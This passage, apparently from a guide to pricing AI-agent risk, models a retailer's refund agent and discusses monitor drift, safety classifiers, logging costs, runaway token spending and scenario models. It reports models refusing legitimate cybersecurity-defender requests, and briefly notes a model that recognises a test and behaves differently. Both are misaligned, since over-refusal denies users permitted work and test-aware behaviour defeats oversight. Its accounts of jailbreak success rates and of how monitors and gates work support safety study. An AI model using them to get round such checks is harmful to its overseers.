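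The anchors have to react quickly, because a monitor that has become stricter will also make the agent look worse. After an alarm about the agent, Li's procedure therefore waits for a set number of further cases to see whether the anchors also raise one. It correctly identified the cause in all 60 runs with an unannounced change of monitor version, and in 110 of the 120 runs in which Li gave the monitor stricter instructions. If both alarms occur close together, the procedure attributes them to the monitor. That is sensible, but the agent could have deteriorated at the same time, so the retailer should repair or recalibrate the monitor and then measure the agent again.

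When the retailer replays stored requests to test for a changed model, it should use the same monitor for both versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) argues that a monitor used this way need not be very accurate, because errors that are the same for both versions cancel. This is nearly right for a failure rate. False positives cancel, but missed failures shrink the measured change, so a rise from 0.4% to 0.8% appears as a rise of only 0.32 percentage points in the flag rate. The paper acknowledges that the comparison cannot reveal a change the monitor cannot detect, or a change in a model that recognises the test and behaves differently during it.

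The monitor's error rates may also differ between versions. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions, where one was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other. Correcting both models' results with a single set of error rates for the monitor made the less accurate model appear 33 points better, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The monitor was much worse at judging one model's answers than the other's. The models came from different developers, and two versions of the same model are probably more alike, but the retailer should still have clerks check some of each version's refunds before trusting the comparison.

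Changes in a system's inputs are easy to detect, but as *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (2020) points out, they don't necessarily mean that the system has become less accurate. They can also raise the failure rate without any change in the system. Suppose the agent fails in 0.3% of ordinary claims and 1.3% of claims about gifts. If gifts make up 10% of requests, the overall failure rate is 0.4%. If their share rises to 40% after Christmas, the overall rate rises to 0.7%. The agent is no worse at either kind of claim, but the retailer still loses money on the additional failures.

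Splitting requests by type can also reveal failures that an overall total hides. In one of Li's experiments, quality fell slightly on a single topic. Separate totals for each topic detected the fall, but a running total across all topics never did at any of the three sampling rates he tried.

New kinds of request can also make an unchanged monitor less accurate. If gift claims raised its false-positive rate from 1% to 1.2%, flags would rise from 1,316 to about 1,515 even if the agent made no more mistakes. Checking the anchors or replaying old requests would not reveal the problem, because both use only old cases. To find the cause, the retailer would need clerks to check a fresh random sample of this month's requests.

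## Finding what drives the risk and what it costs to reduce it

Suppose the clerks' fresh sample shows that gift claims have pushed up the number of wrong refunds. The retailer could send gift claims to staff, lower the agent's refund limit, pay for a better model, or accept the loss. To choose, it needs an estimate of what each option would save and what it would cost. (The retailer's figures are still illustrative.)

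### The four terms of expected loss

For any one type of failure, expected loss is the product of four terms:

expected loss = volume × failure rate × share not caught × severity

The share not caught is the fraction of failures that get past every safeguard and cause a loss. The operator does this multiplication for each type of failure and adds the results. For a refund agent with no checks, the sum is the $64,000 a month given earlier.

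| Failure | Volume | Failure rate | Share not caught | Severity | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | 100,000 | 0.4% | 100% | $60 | $24,000 |
| Disclosure | 100,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 100% | $200,000 | $40,000 |

A risk driver is any measurable factor that raises or lowers risk when it changes, which includes the four terms and anything that affects them. Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the loss from that failure, so the failure rate is not necessarily the best one to reduce first. Halving the rate of disclosures might take months of work on the agent, whereas removing home addresses and payment details from the files it can open might take a day and cut the severity by much more than half.

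Multiplying averages can give a wrong estimate when the terms are related. Suppose 360 of the 400 wrong refunds are for $40 and the other 40 are for $240, for an average of $60. A monitor that catches 80% of them would seem to miss 80 refunds at $60 each, leaving a loss of $4,800. But if those 80 include all 40 of the large refunds, perhaps because fraudsters word their claims carefully, the remaining loss is $11,200. The retailer can avoid this error by treating large and small refunds as separate types of failure.

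Permissions mainly affect severity. An agent that may refund up to $200 cannot lose $5,000 on one request, and an agent that cannot open customer files cannot disclose them. Agents' tools have become more powerful. Srikumar and Nguyen report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (2026) that the share of "action" tools, which edit files, run code or make payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

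Autonomy mainly affects the share of failures not caught, because it determines whether anyone checks an action before it takes effect. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that help run computer networks and cloud services, and describes autonomy as a ladder. Each rung has tools for reading, tools for writing, and gates that the agent cannot bypass, such as an approval or an automatic policy check. Permission to propose a change is separate from permission to carry it out, so a refund agent on a lower rung might draft refunds for a clerk to approve. The survey found fairly strong evidence about agents that read and diagnose, but much less about agents that make changes. An operator that moves its agent up the ladder will therefore tend to have little evidence about how often the agent fails at the actions that can do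 the most damage.

The mix of users affects the failure rate, as the gift claims did. Fraudsters also raise severity, since they ask for the largest refund they can get. A new model version can change any of the terms. It might make fewer mistakes, but with explanations so plausible that the monitor catches a smaller share of them.

Drivers can also affect each other. Suppose requests double to 200,000 in December, while the clerks still have time to review only 1,316 flagged cases. The agent approves 800 wrong refunds and the monitor flags 640 of them, but the clerks can review only half of the flagged cases. They stop 320 wrong refunds and the other 480 go through, compared with 80 in a normal month, so doubling the volume raises the loss from wrong refunds sixfold.

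### Which drivers give a warning

The retailer could have seen December coming. Other drivers only become visible once the money has gone.

| Signal | Term it bears on | When staff can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal demand, planned sales | Volume | Weeks before |
| A higher refund limit, access to another database | Severity | Before the change takes effect |
| Share of requests that are gift claims | Failure rate | The same day |
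| Flagged cases waiting for a clerk | Share not caught | The same day |
| Refunds that a clerk cancelled | Failure rate | The same day, with no loss |
| Confirmed wrong refunds | Failure rate | Up to about three months after |
| Legal costs of a disclosure | Severity | Months or years after |

Risk managers call such signals key risk indicators when they track a risk and key control indicators when they track a safeguard. The early signals are useful only while they predict losses. For example, a rise in gift claims predicts more wrong refunds if the agent still handles those claims badly, but a new version may handle them better. Staff need the late signals to check whether the early ones still predict losses.

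Even a late signal can limit a loss that is still growing. Srikumar and Nguyen cite an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. The same failure could have been much more severe if nobody had noticed for two days, so severity depends partly on how long it takes to notice a failure.

### Which configurations are worth comparing

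A configuration is a choice of model, permissions and checks. Configurations differ in capability (here, how much of the work the agent finishes without help), in cost and in risk. A configuration is worth considering only if no other is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. The configurations that pass this test form the Pareto frontier, and the rest are called dominated.

If the clerks checked 1,316 randomly chosen refunds each month before payment, instead of the 1,316 that the monitor flags, they would stop about five wrong refunds instead of 320. The clerks would cost the same and the agent would do the same share of the work, so random checking is strictly worse for preventing losses. The retailer still needs some random checks to measure the failure rate, and should count them as a measurement cost.

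Which configurations are dominated depends on how the operator measures risk. *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, from the email security company Abnormal AI, compares the scores and prices of 40 AI models on 1,985 artificial emails. Larger models generally scored higher, but each step up cost far more than the one before. Two commercial services designed for quick decisions were on the frontier and scored well above the open models at their price.

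Abnormal AI then switched to a measure closer to its customers' concerns, the share of attacks a model catches when 99% of its alarms must be correct. Most of the models caught only a small fraction by this measure, and only a handful remained on the frontier. Sorting emails is simpler than paying refunds, so the prices and scores don't carry over to agents. But an operator that chooses an agent by its average accuracy could likewise buy one that is poor at avoiding the failure the operator most wants to prevent.

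The refund monitor would do badly at the stricter standard because only about a quarter of its flags are correct. That is tolerable while a clerk checks each flag. If the monitor blocked refunds on its own, it would wrongly refuse 996 customers a month.

### Three ways to run the refund agent

The agent costs $20,000 a month to run, and each case that staff handle costs $4. The retailer is considering three configurations.

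With full autonomy, nobody checks any cases. With staff review, clerks check the 1,316 cases that the monitor flags, which costs $5,264 and stops 320 of the 400 wrong refunds. Staff review doesn't reduce disclosures, because this monitor flags only suspected wrong refunds.

With restricted data access, the agent can read what a customer ordered but not the customer's address or payment details. This cuts the cost of a disclosure from $200,000 to $20,000. The agent can't settle the 5% of requests that need the hidden details, so staff handle those 5,000 cases at a cost of $20,000. The agent handles 95,000 requests instead of 100,000, which reduces both kinds of failure by 5%, assuming staff make no mistakes.

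| Illustrative monthly cost | Full autonomy | Staff review of flagged cases | Restricted data access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Staff | $0 | $5,264 | $20,000 |
| Wrong refunds | $24,000 | $4,800 | $22,800 |
| Disclosures | $40,000 | $40,000 | $3,800 |
| Total | $84,000 | about $70,100 | $66,600 |
| Total if disclosures are ten times rarer | $48,000 | about $34,100 | about $63,200 |

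None of the three options is better than another on both staff time and expected loss. Full autonomy needs the least staff time, restricted access has the lowest expected loss, and staff review falls between them on both. We can identify a single best option by adding everything into one total, but only if we treat an expected dollar of loss as equal to a certain dollar of wages.

Restricted access has the lowest total cost in the first case. If disclosures are ten times rarer, it becomes the most expensive of the three. The retailer would still pay $20,000 for staff, but the restriction would prevent only $3,620 of disclosure losses and $1,200 of wrong refunds.

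Review and restriction act on different terms, so the retailer could also do both. If the flags are spread evenly across requests, the total cost of doing both is about $53,400, well below that of either measure alone. With the rarer disclosures, doing both costs about $49,900, which is more than review alone.

Safeguards can also change which model costs least overall. Suppose a smaller model would cost $12,000 a month less to run but pay 600 wrong refunds instead of 400. Under full autonomy, the extra mistakes cost exactly what the model saves. With staff review, the clerks stop most of the extra mistakes, and the smaller model saves about $9,000 a month overall. A retailer that chose its model before its safeguards would miss this difference.

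### The break-even disclosure rate

At some rate of disclosures between these two cases, the restriction exactly pays for itself. Let p be the chance that a request leads to a disclosure. Under full autonomy, running costs and wrong refunds come to $44,000, and disclosures add 100,000 × $200,000 × p:

full autonomy = $44,000 + $20 billion × p

Under restricted access, running costs, staff and wrong refunds come to $62,800, and disclosures add 95,000 × $20,000 × p:

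restricted access = $62,800 + $1.9 billion × p

The two costs are equal when $18.1 billion × p = $18,800, which gives p = 0.00000104, or about one disclosure per 960,000 requests. If disclosures are more frequent than that, the restriction is cheaper than full autonomy.

The break-even rate depends on what the restriction is compared with. If the retailer already has staff review and is deciding whether to add the restriction, the break-even rate is similar, about one disclosure per 930,000. If the restriction would replace staff review, the break-even rate is higher, about one per 550,000. The assumed rate of one per 500,000 is only slightly above that, and confirming such a rate would take years of records.

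Expected totals also don't show how large losses can be in a bad month. Even with the rarer disclosures, the restriction lowers the 95% ES of disclosure losses from $80,000 to $7,600. A small retailer that could not survive a lawsuit might reasonably pay the extra $15,200 a month, much as it pays for insurance, but a large chain with the same agent probably would not.

### What classifiers cost

Anthropic has published measured costs for its constitutional classifiers, which are models that monitor conversations with a chatbot and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These classifiers wouldn't stop a wrong refund, but the measurements show how far the cost of a safeguard can fall.

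The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

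In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared a system of the older design with three successors. They paid people to attack each system and counted the serious vulnerabilities these people found.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, checking requests and answers separately | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
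| One classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small classifier then large | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Taken at face value, the third system dominates the first two because it costs less, refuses less often and has a lower rate of vulnerabilities. The last two systems are both on the frontier. The version with a probe costs about an eighth as much as the other but refuses slightly more often.

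The differences in cost are much better established than the differences in security. If the probe version were as easy to break as the third system, there would still be about a 48% chance of attackers finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The questions and rewards given to the attackers also changed over the course of the tests.

Most of the savings came from reducing the compute needed for the first check. In the third system, a small classifier read every exchange and passed about 10% to a larger one that used three times as much compute per exchange. The small classifier still accounted for about 77% of the compute because it read everything. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers the chatbot's own model produces while writing its answer. They estimate that a probe on one mid-sized model needs about 377,000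 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier.

Anthropic says the final system uses roughly 1% of computing and that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05% of traffic. The improvement from the design itself looks smaller, at about a third, because the older design that Cunningham and colleagues set up for comparison refused 0.073% of traffic.

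Overhead like this could determine whether a monitor is worthwhile for the retailer. The comparison above included the cost of the clerks who review flagged cases but not the monitor's computing cost. If the agent's entire $20,000 monthly running cost were model charges, a monitor that added 23.7% would cost $4,740 a month, about a third of what staff review saves, while one that added 1% would cost $200.

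### Who pays for false refusals

An average refusal rate can hide how badly refusals affect a few users. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, examined 2,390 exchanges between language models and students who were defending live systems in a cybersecurity competition. All the requests were legitimate, but the models themselves, rather than separate classifiers, refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and none about analysing logs. Requests containing words such as "exploit" and "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, even when students explained that they were defenders.

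If defenders make up a small fraction of users, a rate like this barely affects the overall average. So an operator should estimate false refusals for its own users instead of using the developer's figure. A retailer that sells swimming-pool chemicals would probably trigger weapons filters more often than one that sells kettles.

More capable models may also need stricter safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that are almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Without them, Fable 5 would be as good at hacking as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had decided not to release to the general public. Suspicious requests to Fable 5 go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On one of Fable 5's first days, the question "What is protein?" triggered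 the switch, though Anthropic soon fixed that case. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic had expected fewer than 5% of sessions to fall back to the weaker model, and that an immunologist triggered the filters with ordinary cancer terminology.

Switching to a weaker model is less annoying than refusing, but the retailer has to record which model answered, since it may not be the one it requested. Otherwise its failure rate will combine the results of both models.

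### What logging and human review cost

Srikumar and Nguyen use the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. They argue that keeping and processing a record of every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange with other agents would become impractical, though they don't quantify this. They recommend recording less detail and monitoring high-stakes uses more heavily than low-stakes ones. At present, they write, companies choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets.

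They also cite network security, where companies cut costs by logging perhaps one data packet in every 1,000. Sampling at that rate would miss almost every disclosure. The retailer would do better to keep the metadata for every request, which is cheap to store, and save the full content only for a sample and for anything a monitor flags.

Flagging cases is starting to require very little compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after responding. Because the model has already processed the conversation, the assessment adds only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78%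 and 94% figures measure agreement with that classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both missed.

In security work, having people review false alarms can cost far more than the computing. SC Media's *AI security’s cost bottleneck isn’t tokens* reports an analysis by Contrast Security in which a language model scanned 1.8 million lines of code for vulnerabilities. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If an engineer paid $150,000 a year spent half an hour on each finding, checking them all would cost about $128,000, or about 400 times as much as the scan.

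The half hour is an assumption, and Contrast Security sells security software, so it presumably has an interest in making AI scanners look expensive. But the company also found that three runs of the same scanner on a smaller sample agreed on only about 17% of findings. If the severity ratings also change from run to run, a team can't save much by checking only the severe findings.

Each finding in that example costs about $36 to check, compared with $4 for each of the retailer's cases. One in four of the retailer's flags is a real failure, and catching a real failure saves $60, so reviewing a flag saves about $15 on average, almost four times what it costs. If each check cost the retailer $36, staff review would cost more than twice what it saved, and the retailer would need a monitor with far fewer false alarms.

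Review also gets worse as the number of alarms grows. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout, and that analysts who face thousands of alerts a day routinely miss critical ones. If a retailer lowers its monitor's threshold to flag more wrong refunds, its clerks may catch fewer of them because they have more alarms to review.

### Running costs that run away

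The comparison of configurations also treats the $20,000 running cost as fixed, but an agent that keeps retrying a failed step can spend far more than its operator intended. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents of this kind from 2023 to 2026, in 21 software projects for building or running agents. Each comes from a public report on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. In another case, a user of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code spent $235 in four days.

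Khan adds 47 related entries, mostly requests for spending controls and acknowledgements by project maintainers that such controls were missing. He sorts all 110 entries into eight mechanisms. The most common were retry loops (27 entries) and poor visibility of costs (22). In others, the text the agent sent to the model grew at each step, or the agent handed work to several other agents that all spent at once. Two people who classified the entries separately agreed well on the type of each case but only moderately on its mechanism, so the counts by mechanism are rough.

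Khan stresses that the catalogue cannot show how common overruns are. He looked for projects and reports that mentioned cost problems and did not count the agents that ran without trouble. The catalogue therefore gives the retailer some idea of the severity in the four-part formula, but not the failure rate. Even the severities may not be typical, because companies seldom describe their losses on a public site. SC Media repeats a claim, first reported by Axios, that one company accidentally spent $500 million in a month on Claude because it had set no limits for its employees. If that is even roughly true, the worst overruns are far larger than any in Khan's catalogue.

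The catalogue does establish that overruns recur across independently built projects. Maintainers often repaired a fault within days of a report, but Khan found no case in which anyone fixed one before at least one user had paid for an overrun.

A limit on the number of steps is a poor substitute for a limit on spending. In Khan's tests, agents with only a step limit exceeded a very small spending cap by up to 1,395%, because some models write much longer answers than others. Controls that added up spending after each call allowed one call too many. A control that reserved the estimated cost before each call stayed under the cap, though by default it reserved several times the actual cost. It also could not reliably cap spending on models with billed hidden reasoning, because the amount of reasoning is hard to predict.

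### Harms that should not have a price

In its calculation, the retailer prices the disclosure of customer files at $200,000. Some customers may be hiding from a violent former partner, and a disclosed address could get one of them killed. Many people would object to pricing such a harm, because a large enough saving on staff can then justify it. The retailer would also be saving money by putting customers at risk who had no say in the decision. Raising the figure to $2 million doesn't answer the objection, because a larger saving could still justify the harm.

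One reply is to treat these harms as hard limits. The retailer first rules out every configuration that crosses a limit, then compares the cost and expected loss of those that remain. If the agent must never be able to read a home address, this rules out both full autonomy and staff review. The retailer is left with restricted access, even if disclosures are so rare that restricted access costs $15,200 a month more than full autonomy. The gates that Bilal and colleagues describe can enforce such a limit, because the agent can't bypass them however large the expected benefit.

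Hard limits work best when they apply to something the operator controls. The retailer can enforce and check a rule such as "No access to home addresses." A rule of "No disclosures, ever" would exclude every configuration, even one staffed entirely by clerks, because clerks also send files to the wrong people. To write a workable rule, the retailer also has to anticipate the harm. Srikumar and Nguyen therefore argue against relying on restrictions alone, and say that monitoring is needed for the failures nobody predicted.

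With the rarer disclosures, restricted access is worth its cost only if an unrestricted disclosure does at least $959,000 of harm. A critic could say that a retailer that insists on restricted access as a hard limit is therefore pricing the harm at that much or more. The retailer should know what its limit costs, but it can owe its customers the safety of their addresses without pricing the harm, just as people keep many promises without working out what breaking them would be worth.

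## Modelling losses with scenarios

The calculations so far leave out an update that matches customers to the wrong files and causes dozens of disclosures at once. The retailer has never released such an update, so its records contain no failure rate for one. It can still include the possibility by using a scenario model, which splits a possible loss into linked events, gives each event a probability distribution, and computes the total. (The retailer's figures are still illustrative.)

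### Building and running the model

Suppose the retailer updates the agent once a month. Its staff split the bad-update scenario into two events. First, the update breaks the matching of customers to files, and then the agent discloses files until somebody notices. They put the chance that an update breaks the matching at 1 in 200. They assume that the agent would then disclose either 10 files or 50, with equal chances, depending on how quickly somebody notices. Each disclosure still costs $200,000, and ordinary disclosures continue at 0.2 a month.

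Monte Carlo simulation combines these distributions into a total. A computer draws a random value for every event, adds up the loss for that simulated month, and repeats this many times. For ordinary disclosures, it might draw a number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.819 means no disclosure, one from 0.819 to 0.982 means one disclosure, and anything higher means two or more. Another draw determines whether the update is bad, and if it is, a further draw selects either 10 or 50 files.

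After simulating 100,000 months, staff sort the months from smallest loss to largest. The average loss across all the months is the expected loss. The loss in the 95,000th month is the 95% VaR, and the average loss over the last 5,000 months is the 95% ES. This model is simple enough to calculate by hand.

| Illustrative monthly disclosure loss | No bad updates | 1 update in 2,000 is bad | 1 update in 200 is bad |
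|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $40,000 | $43,000 | $70,000 |
| 95% VaR | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 95% ES | about $275,000 | about $333,000 | about $860,000 |

Bad updates leave the VaR where it was, but at 1 in 200 they more than triple the ES.

The ES therefore depends heavily on the 1 in 200 figure, which is a guess. Simulating four times as many months would halve the random error in the averages, but it wouldn't make the guess any more certain.

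### Linking the events

In the bad-update scenario, one event simply has to happen before the other. For looser links, modellers often use Markov chains or copulas.

A Markov chain describes a system that moves between a few states, where the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Suppose the retailer's fraud filter is either working or down each day. If it is working today, it has a 1% chance of being down tomorrow. If it is down today, it has a 50% chance of still being down tomorrow. Over a long period, the filter is down on about 2% of days.

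If the days were independent, the filter would be down on two consecutive days about 0.04% of the time. In the Markov chain, this happens about 1% of the time, or 25 times as often. One outage in 16 lasts at least five days. A model that used only the 2% figure would almost never produce outages that long, so it would underestimate losses in the worst months.

A copula is a rule for how strongly several quantities move together. It doesn't change the distribution of each quantity, so staff can estimate each one separately and add the link afterwards. For example, they might have one distribution for the number of fraud attempts in a month and another for the number of cases waiting for a clerk. Both will be in their worst 5% in one month out of 400 if they are independent, and in one month out of 20 if they always rise and fall together. A Gaussian copula, which links quantities the way a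 joint normal distribution does, gives about one month in 80 when the correlation is 0.5.

The choice of copula matters most for extreme losses. With this Gaussian copula, when fraud attempts are in their worst 5% of months, the backlog has a 24% chance of being in its worst 5% too. For the worst 0.1% of months, the chance falls to about 5%. In a crisis, the two may well be more strongly linked than this. Other copulas link extremes more strongly, but an operator with two years of monthly records has little evidence for choosing between them.

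### Perrier's logistics workflow

Researchers often test an AI model in isolation, but a company cares about how the model affects the whole process it is part of. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies both kinds of link to an invented logistics company that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse, and delivers them. The paper compares the company without AI, with AI only for picking, and with AI at all three stages.

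At each stage, AI improves ordinary performance but adds a small chance of something unusual.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI, usually | With AI, rarely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error, in percent | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 15 | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 10 | Lognormal, mean 3.74, in about 2% of runs |
| Picking time | Gamma, mean 10 | Gamma, mean 8 | Pareto, in 2% of runs |
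| Delivery time | Lognormal, mean about 3.1 | Lognormal, mean about 2.4 | Weibull |

The normal distribution is the bell curve. Gamma and lognormal distributions never produce negative values and have a longer tail on the right. A Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, so it occasionally produces a value many times the usual size. Engineers often use the Weibull distribution for times to failure.

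In one version of the model, a Gaussian copula links the stages, so that large forecast errors tend to go with slow picking and, less strongly, slow picking with slow delivery. The other version is a Markov chain in which each stage is operational, in minor failure or in major failure, and its cost depends on that state. In this version, AI makes minor failures less likely but adds a direct transition to major failure.

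| Model | Use of AI | Mean | 95% VaR | 95% ES | Chance of a very high total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | None | 12.97 | 42.84 | 50.45 | 17% |
| Copula | Picking only | 10.86 | 37.78 | 44.82 | 11% |
| Copula | All stages | 11.83 | 30.58 | 63.09 | 5% |
| Markov chain | None | 39.57 | 91.44 | 129.83 | 4% |
| Markov chain | Picking only | 40.36 | 127.64 | 165.64 | 6% |
| Markov chain | All stages | 43.94 | 166.60 | 210.77 | 11% |

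A "very high total" is one above 30 in the copula model and above 100 in the Markov model. In the copula model, using AI everywhere lowers the VaR by more than a quarter and raises the ES by a quarter. In the Markov model, the mean, the VaR and the ES all rise with each additional use of AI.

Perrier assumed every input, so the results aren't evidence about real logistics companies. The paper doesn't give the correlations, the chances of moving between states, or the parameters of the Pareto and Weibull distributions, so nobody could reproduce the tables from it. The two versions also give different mean totals for the company before it adopts any AI, 13 in one and 40 in the other.

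The total is hard to interpret because the copula model adds the forecast error, a percentage that can be negative, to the picking and delivery times. An error of −15 more than cancels the 13 units of time that picking and delivery take on average. With the inputs in the table, roughly a fifth of the runs without AI would have a total below zero. VaR also falls mostly because a forecaster with smaller errors adds smaller percentages to the total. A usable model would convert the errors and delays into money before adding them.

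The rare forecast errors are not extreme either. They average 3.74, while ordinary errors with AI have a standard deviation of 10 and an average size of about 8. The rare errors therefore can't explain the rise in ES.

Picking doesn't seem to explain the rise in ES with AI at every stage either. If AI picking never went wrong, the mean total with AI in picking only would be about 11.1, and the reported mean is slightly lower at 10.86. If the rare failures had taken 100 units of time instead of 8, they would have added almost 2 to the mean. The rise therefore probably comes from the delivery stage, or from a few extreme draws in that set of runs.

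Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers mean outcomes but makes the tail heavier. The Markov results contradict the claim about means, and both VaR and ES fall in the copula results for picking, which contradicts the claim about tails.

The exercise demonstrates that VaR can fall while ES rises when a system improves on ordinary days but gains a rare new way to fail. This follows from how the two measures work, so it doesn't depend on Perrier's inputs. A disaster that happens in 2% of runs lies beyond the 95% point and may barely affect VaR. Comparing a workflow with and without AI is also good practice, because the old process had risks too and an operator needs to know what the AI adds.

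### Borrowing a distribution

The retailer has no history of bad agent updates, but it may have ten years of records on updates to its website. It could look up how often it had to reverse a website update and use that rate for the agent. Perrier calls this kind of borrowed distribution a lookalike distribution and describes two ways to adapt it.

One is to keep the borrowed distribution for ordinary cases and add a heavy tail for disasters. With probability 1 − ε, the model draws from the borrowed distribution, and with probability ε it draws from a distribution of extreme losses:

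adapted distribution = (1 − ε) × borrowed distribution + ε × extreme distribution

Experts choose ε and the heaviness of the tail, then revise them as incidents occur or do not. This puts the disaster into the model, whereas a borrowed distribution alone includes only the old system's disasters. However, the largest modelled losses depend almost entirely on the experts' choices.

The other way is to start with the borrowed distribution unchanged and refit it as the AI system produces records. After each refit, staff run a statistical test of whether its shape still fits the records, and replace the distribution if it doesn't. This is more objective and works well for common outcomes. If the retailer borrows its clerks' rate of wrong refunds, checking a random sample of the agent's decisions for one month will correct most of the error in that rate.

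Staff learn much less about disasters from refitting. One test that Perrier suggests, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between the share of records below each value and the share that the distribution predicts. If 2% of the agent's tasks end in a disaster that the distribution leaves out, the gap is about two percentage points, and the test needs roughly 4,600 records to detect it. If 0.1% of tasks do, the test needs about 1.8 million. Staff would do better to count the disasters directly, though until one happens they have only the borrowed tail to go on.

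Perrier also sketches a method for when records are scarce, in which an operator asks a language model to invent some outcomes and fits the distribution to them. This is an easy way to get a first guess, but invented outcomes contain no new information about the system, so the operator should not count them as records or use them to narrow its range of estimates.

A borrowed distribution is most likely to mislead when the two systems fail for different reasons or at different speeds. The retailer could reasonably borrow the share of website updates that go wrong, but it shouldn't borrow the time it takes to notice them. A broken website update is obvious within minutes because customers can't load the page, while a broken agent update might take longer to notice if it produces polite, well-written replies with the wrong customer's file attached.

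Records from clerks who do the same job may give a fair estimate of the agent's average loss but still badly understate its worst month. A clerk who misunderstands a rule handles perhaps 60 cases a day, while the agent handles more than 3,000 and may misapply the rule to all of them. Copies of one agent also tend to make the same mistakes, while different clerks tend to make different ones.

The old records also contain only the failures that somebody noticed. If clerks sent files to the wrong people and no one complained, the disclosure rate the retailer takes from them will be too low, and the retailer will be no more likely to notice the agent's disclosures than it was to notice the clerks'.

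### SaferAI's risk models

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published three papers that apply scenario models to the risks of advanced AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as scenario building combined with risk estimation. Scenario building sets out each step from a hazard, such as a model's skill at writing malicious software, to a harm, such as a hospital that can't open its records. Risk estimation assigns a likelihood to the steps and a size to the harm.

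Touzet and colleagues argue that risk modelling needs both scenarios and estimates. Scenarios identify routes to harm that estimates alone would leave out, and estimates let people weigh a risk against a cost or a benefit. They complain that published estimates for AI mostly measure what models can do, which is only an input to a risk model. A model's score on a hacking test doesn't show how many criminals would use the model, whom they would attack, or what the victims would lose.

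They accept broad categories of likelihood and impact, like those in the UK's National Risk Register, where data are too poor for precise numbers. They also looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for everything else. Firm guarantees are difficult for current AI models because nobody designed their internal workings piece by piece.

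The two companion papers put numbers on one kind of risk, criminals and governments using AI for cyberattacks. This is a different problem from an operator's own agent failing, but the structure is similar to the retailer's calculation of expected loss. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply four terms:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

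Scenario models split an attack's chance of success into steps that the attacker must complete, such as getting into a network and moving between its machines. Each step has a probability of success, assuming the previous step succeeded, and multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the whole attack works. If an attack has ten steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the attack succeeds about 35% of the time. If AI raised each step to 95%, the attack would succeed about 60% of the time.

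A single difficult step in an attack can matter more than all the easy ones. If AI raised the chance of success at one step from 5% to 50% and nothing else changed, successful attacks would become ten times as common. Finding such bottlenecks helps defenders even if the rest of the estimates are poor.

Splitting a scenario into more steps does not always improve the model. Smaller steps can be easier to estimate, but a detailed model leaves out methods that nobody has listed, whereas an expert who considers "getting into the network" as a whole can allow for them. Experts may also imagine different methods for different steps, so that the product of their estimates describes an attack that no one would carry out.

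### Where the experts' numbers come from

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models, covering attacks from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they first estimated the harm without AI, using crime statistics, case studies and a review by a specialist.

Their model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies shows how much judgement this takes. One input was the number of criminal groups of a certain skill that use one particular kind of attack. They assumed there were 700 affiliates, the groups and individuals who carry out attacks using another gang's ransomware, and that 200 of these were groups with the right skill. They then assumed that 40% of those groups attack companies of the right size, that 40% of those both lock and steal the victim's data,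 and that 29% of those get in through a flaw in public-facing software. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

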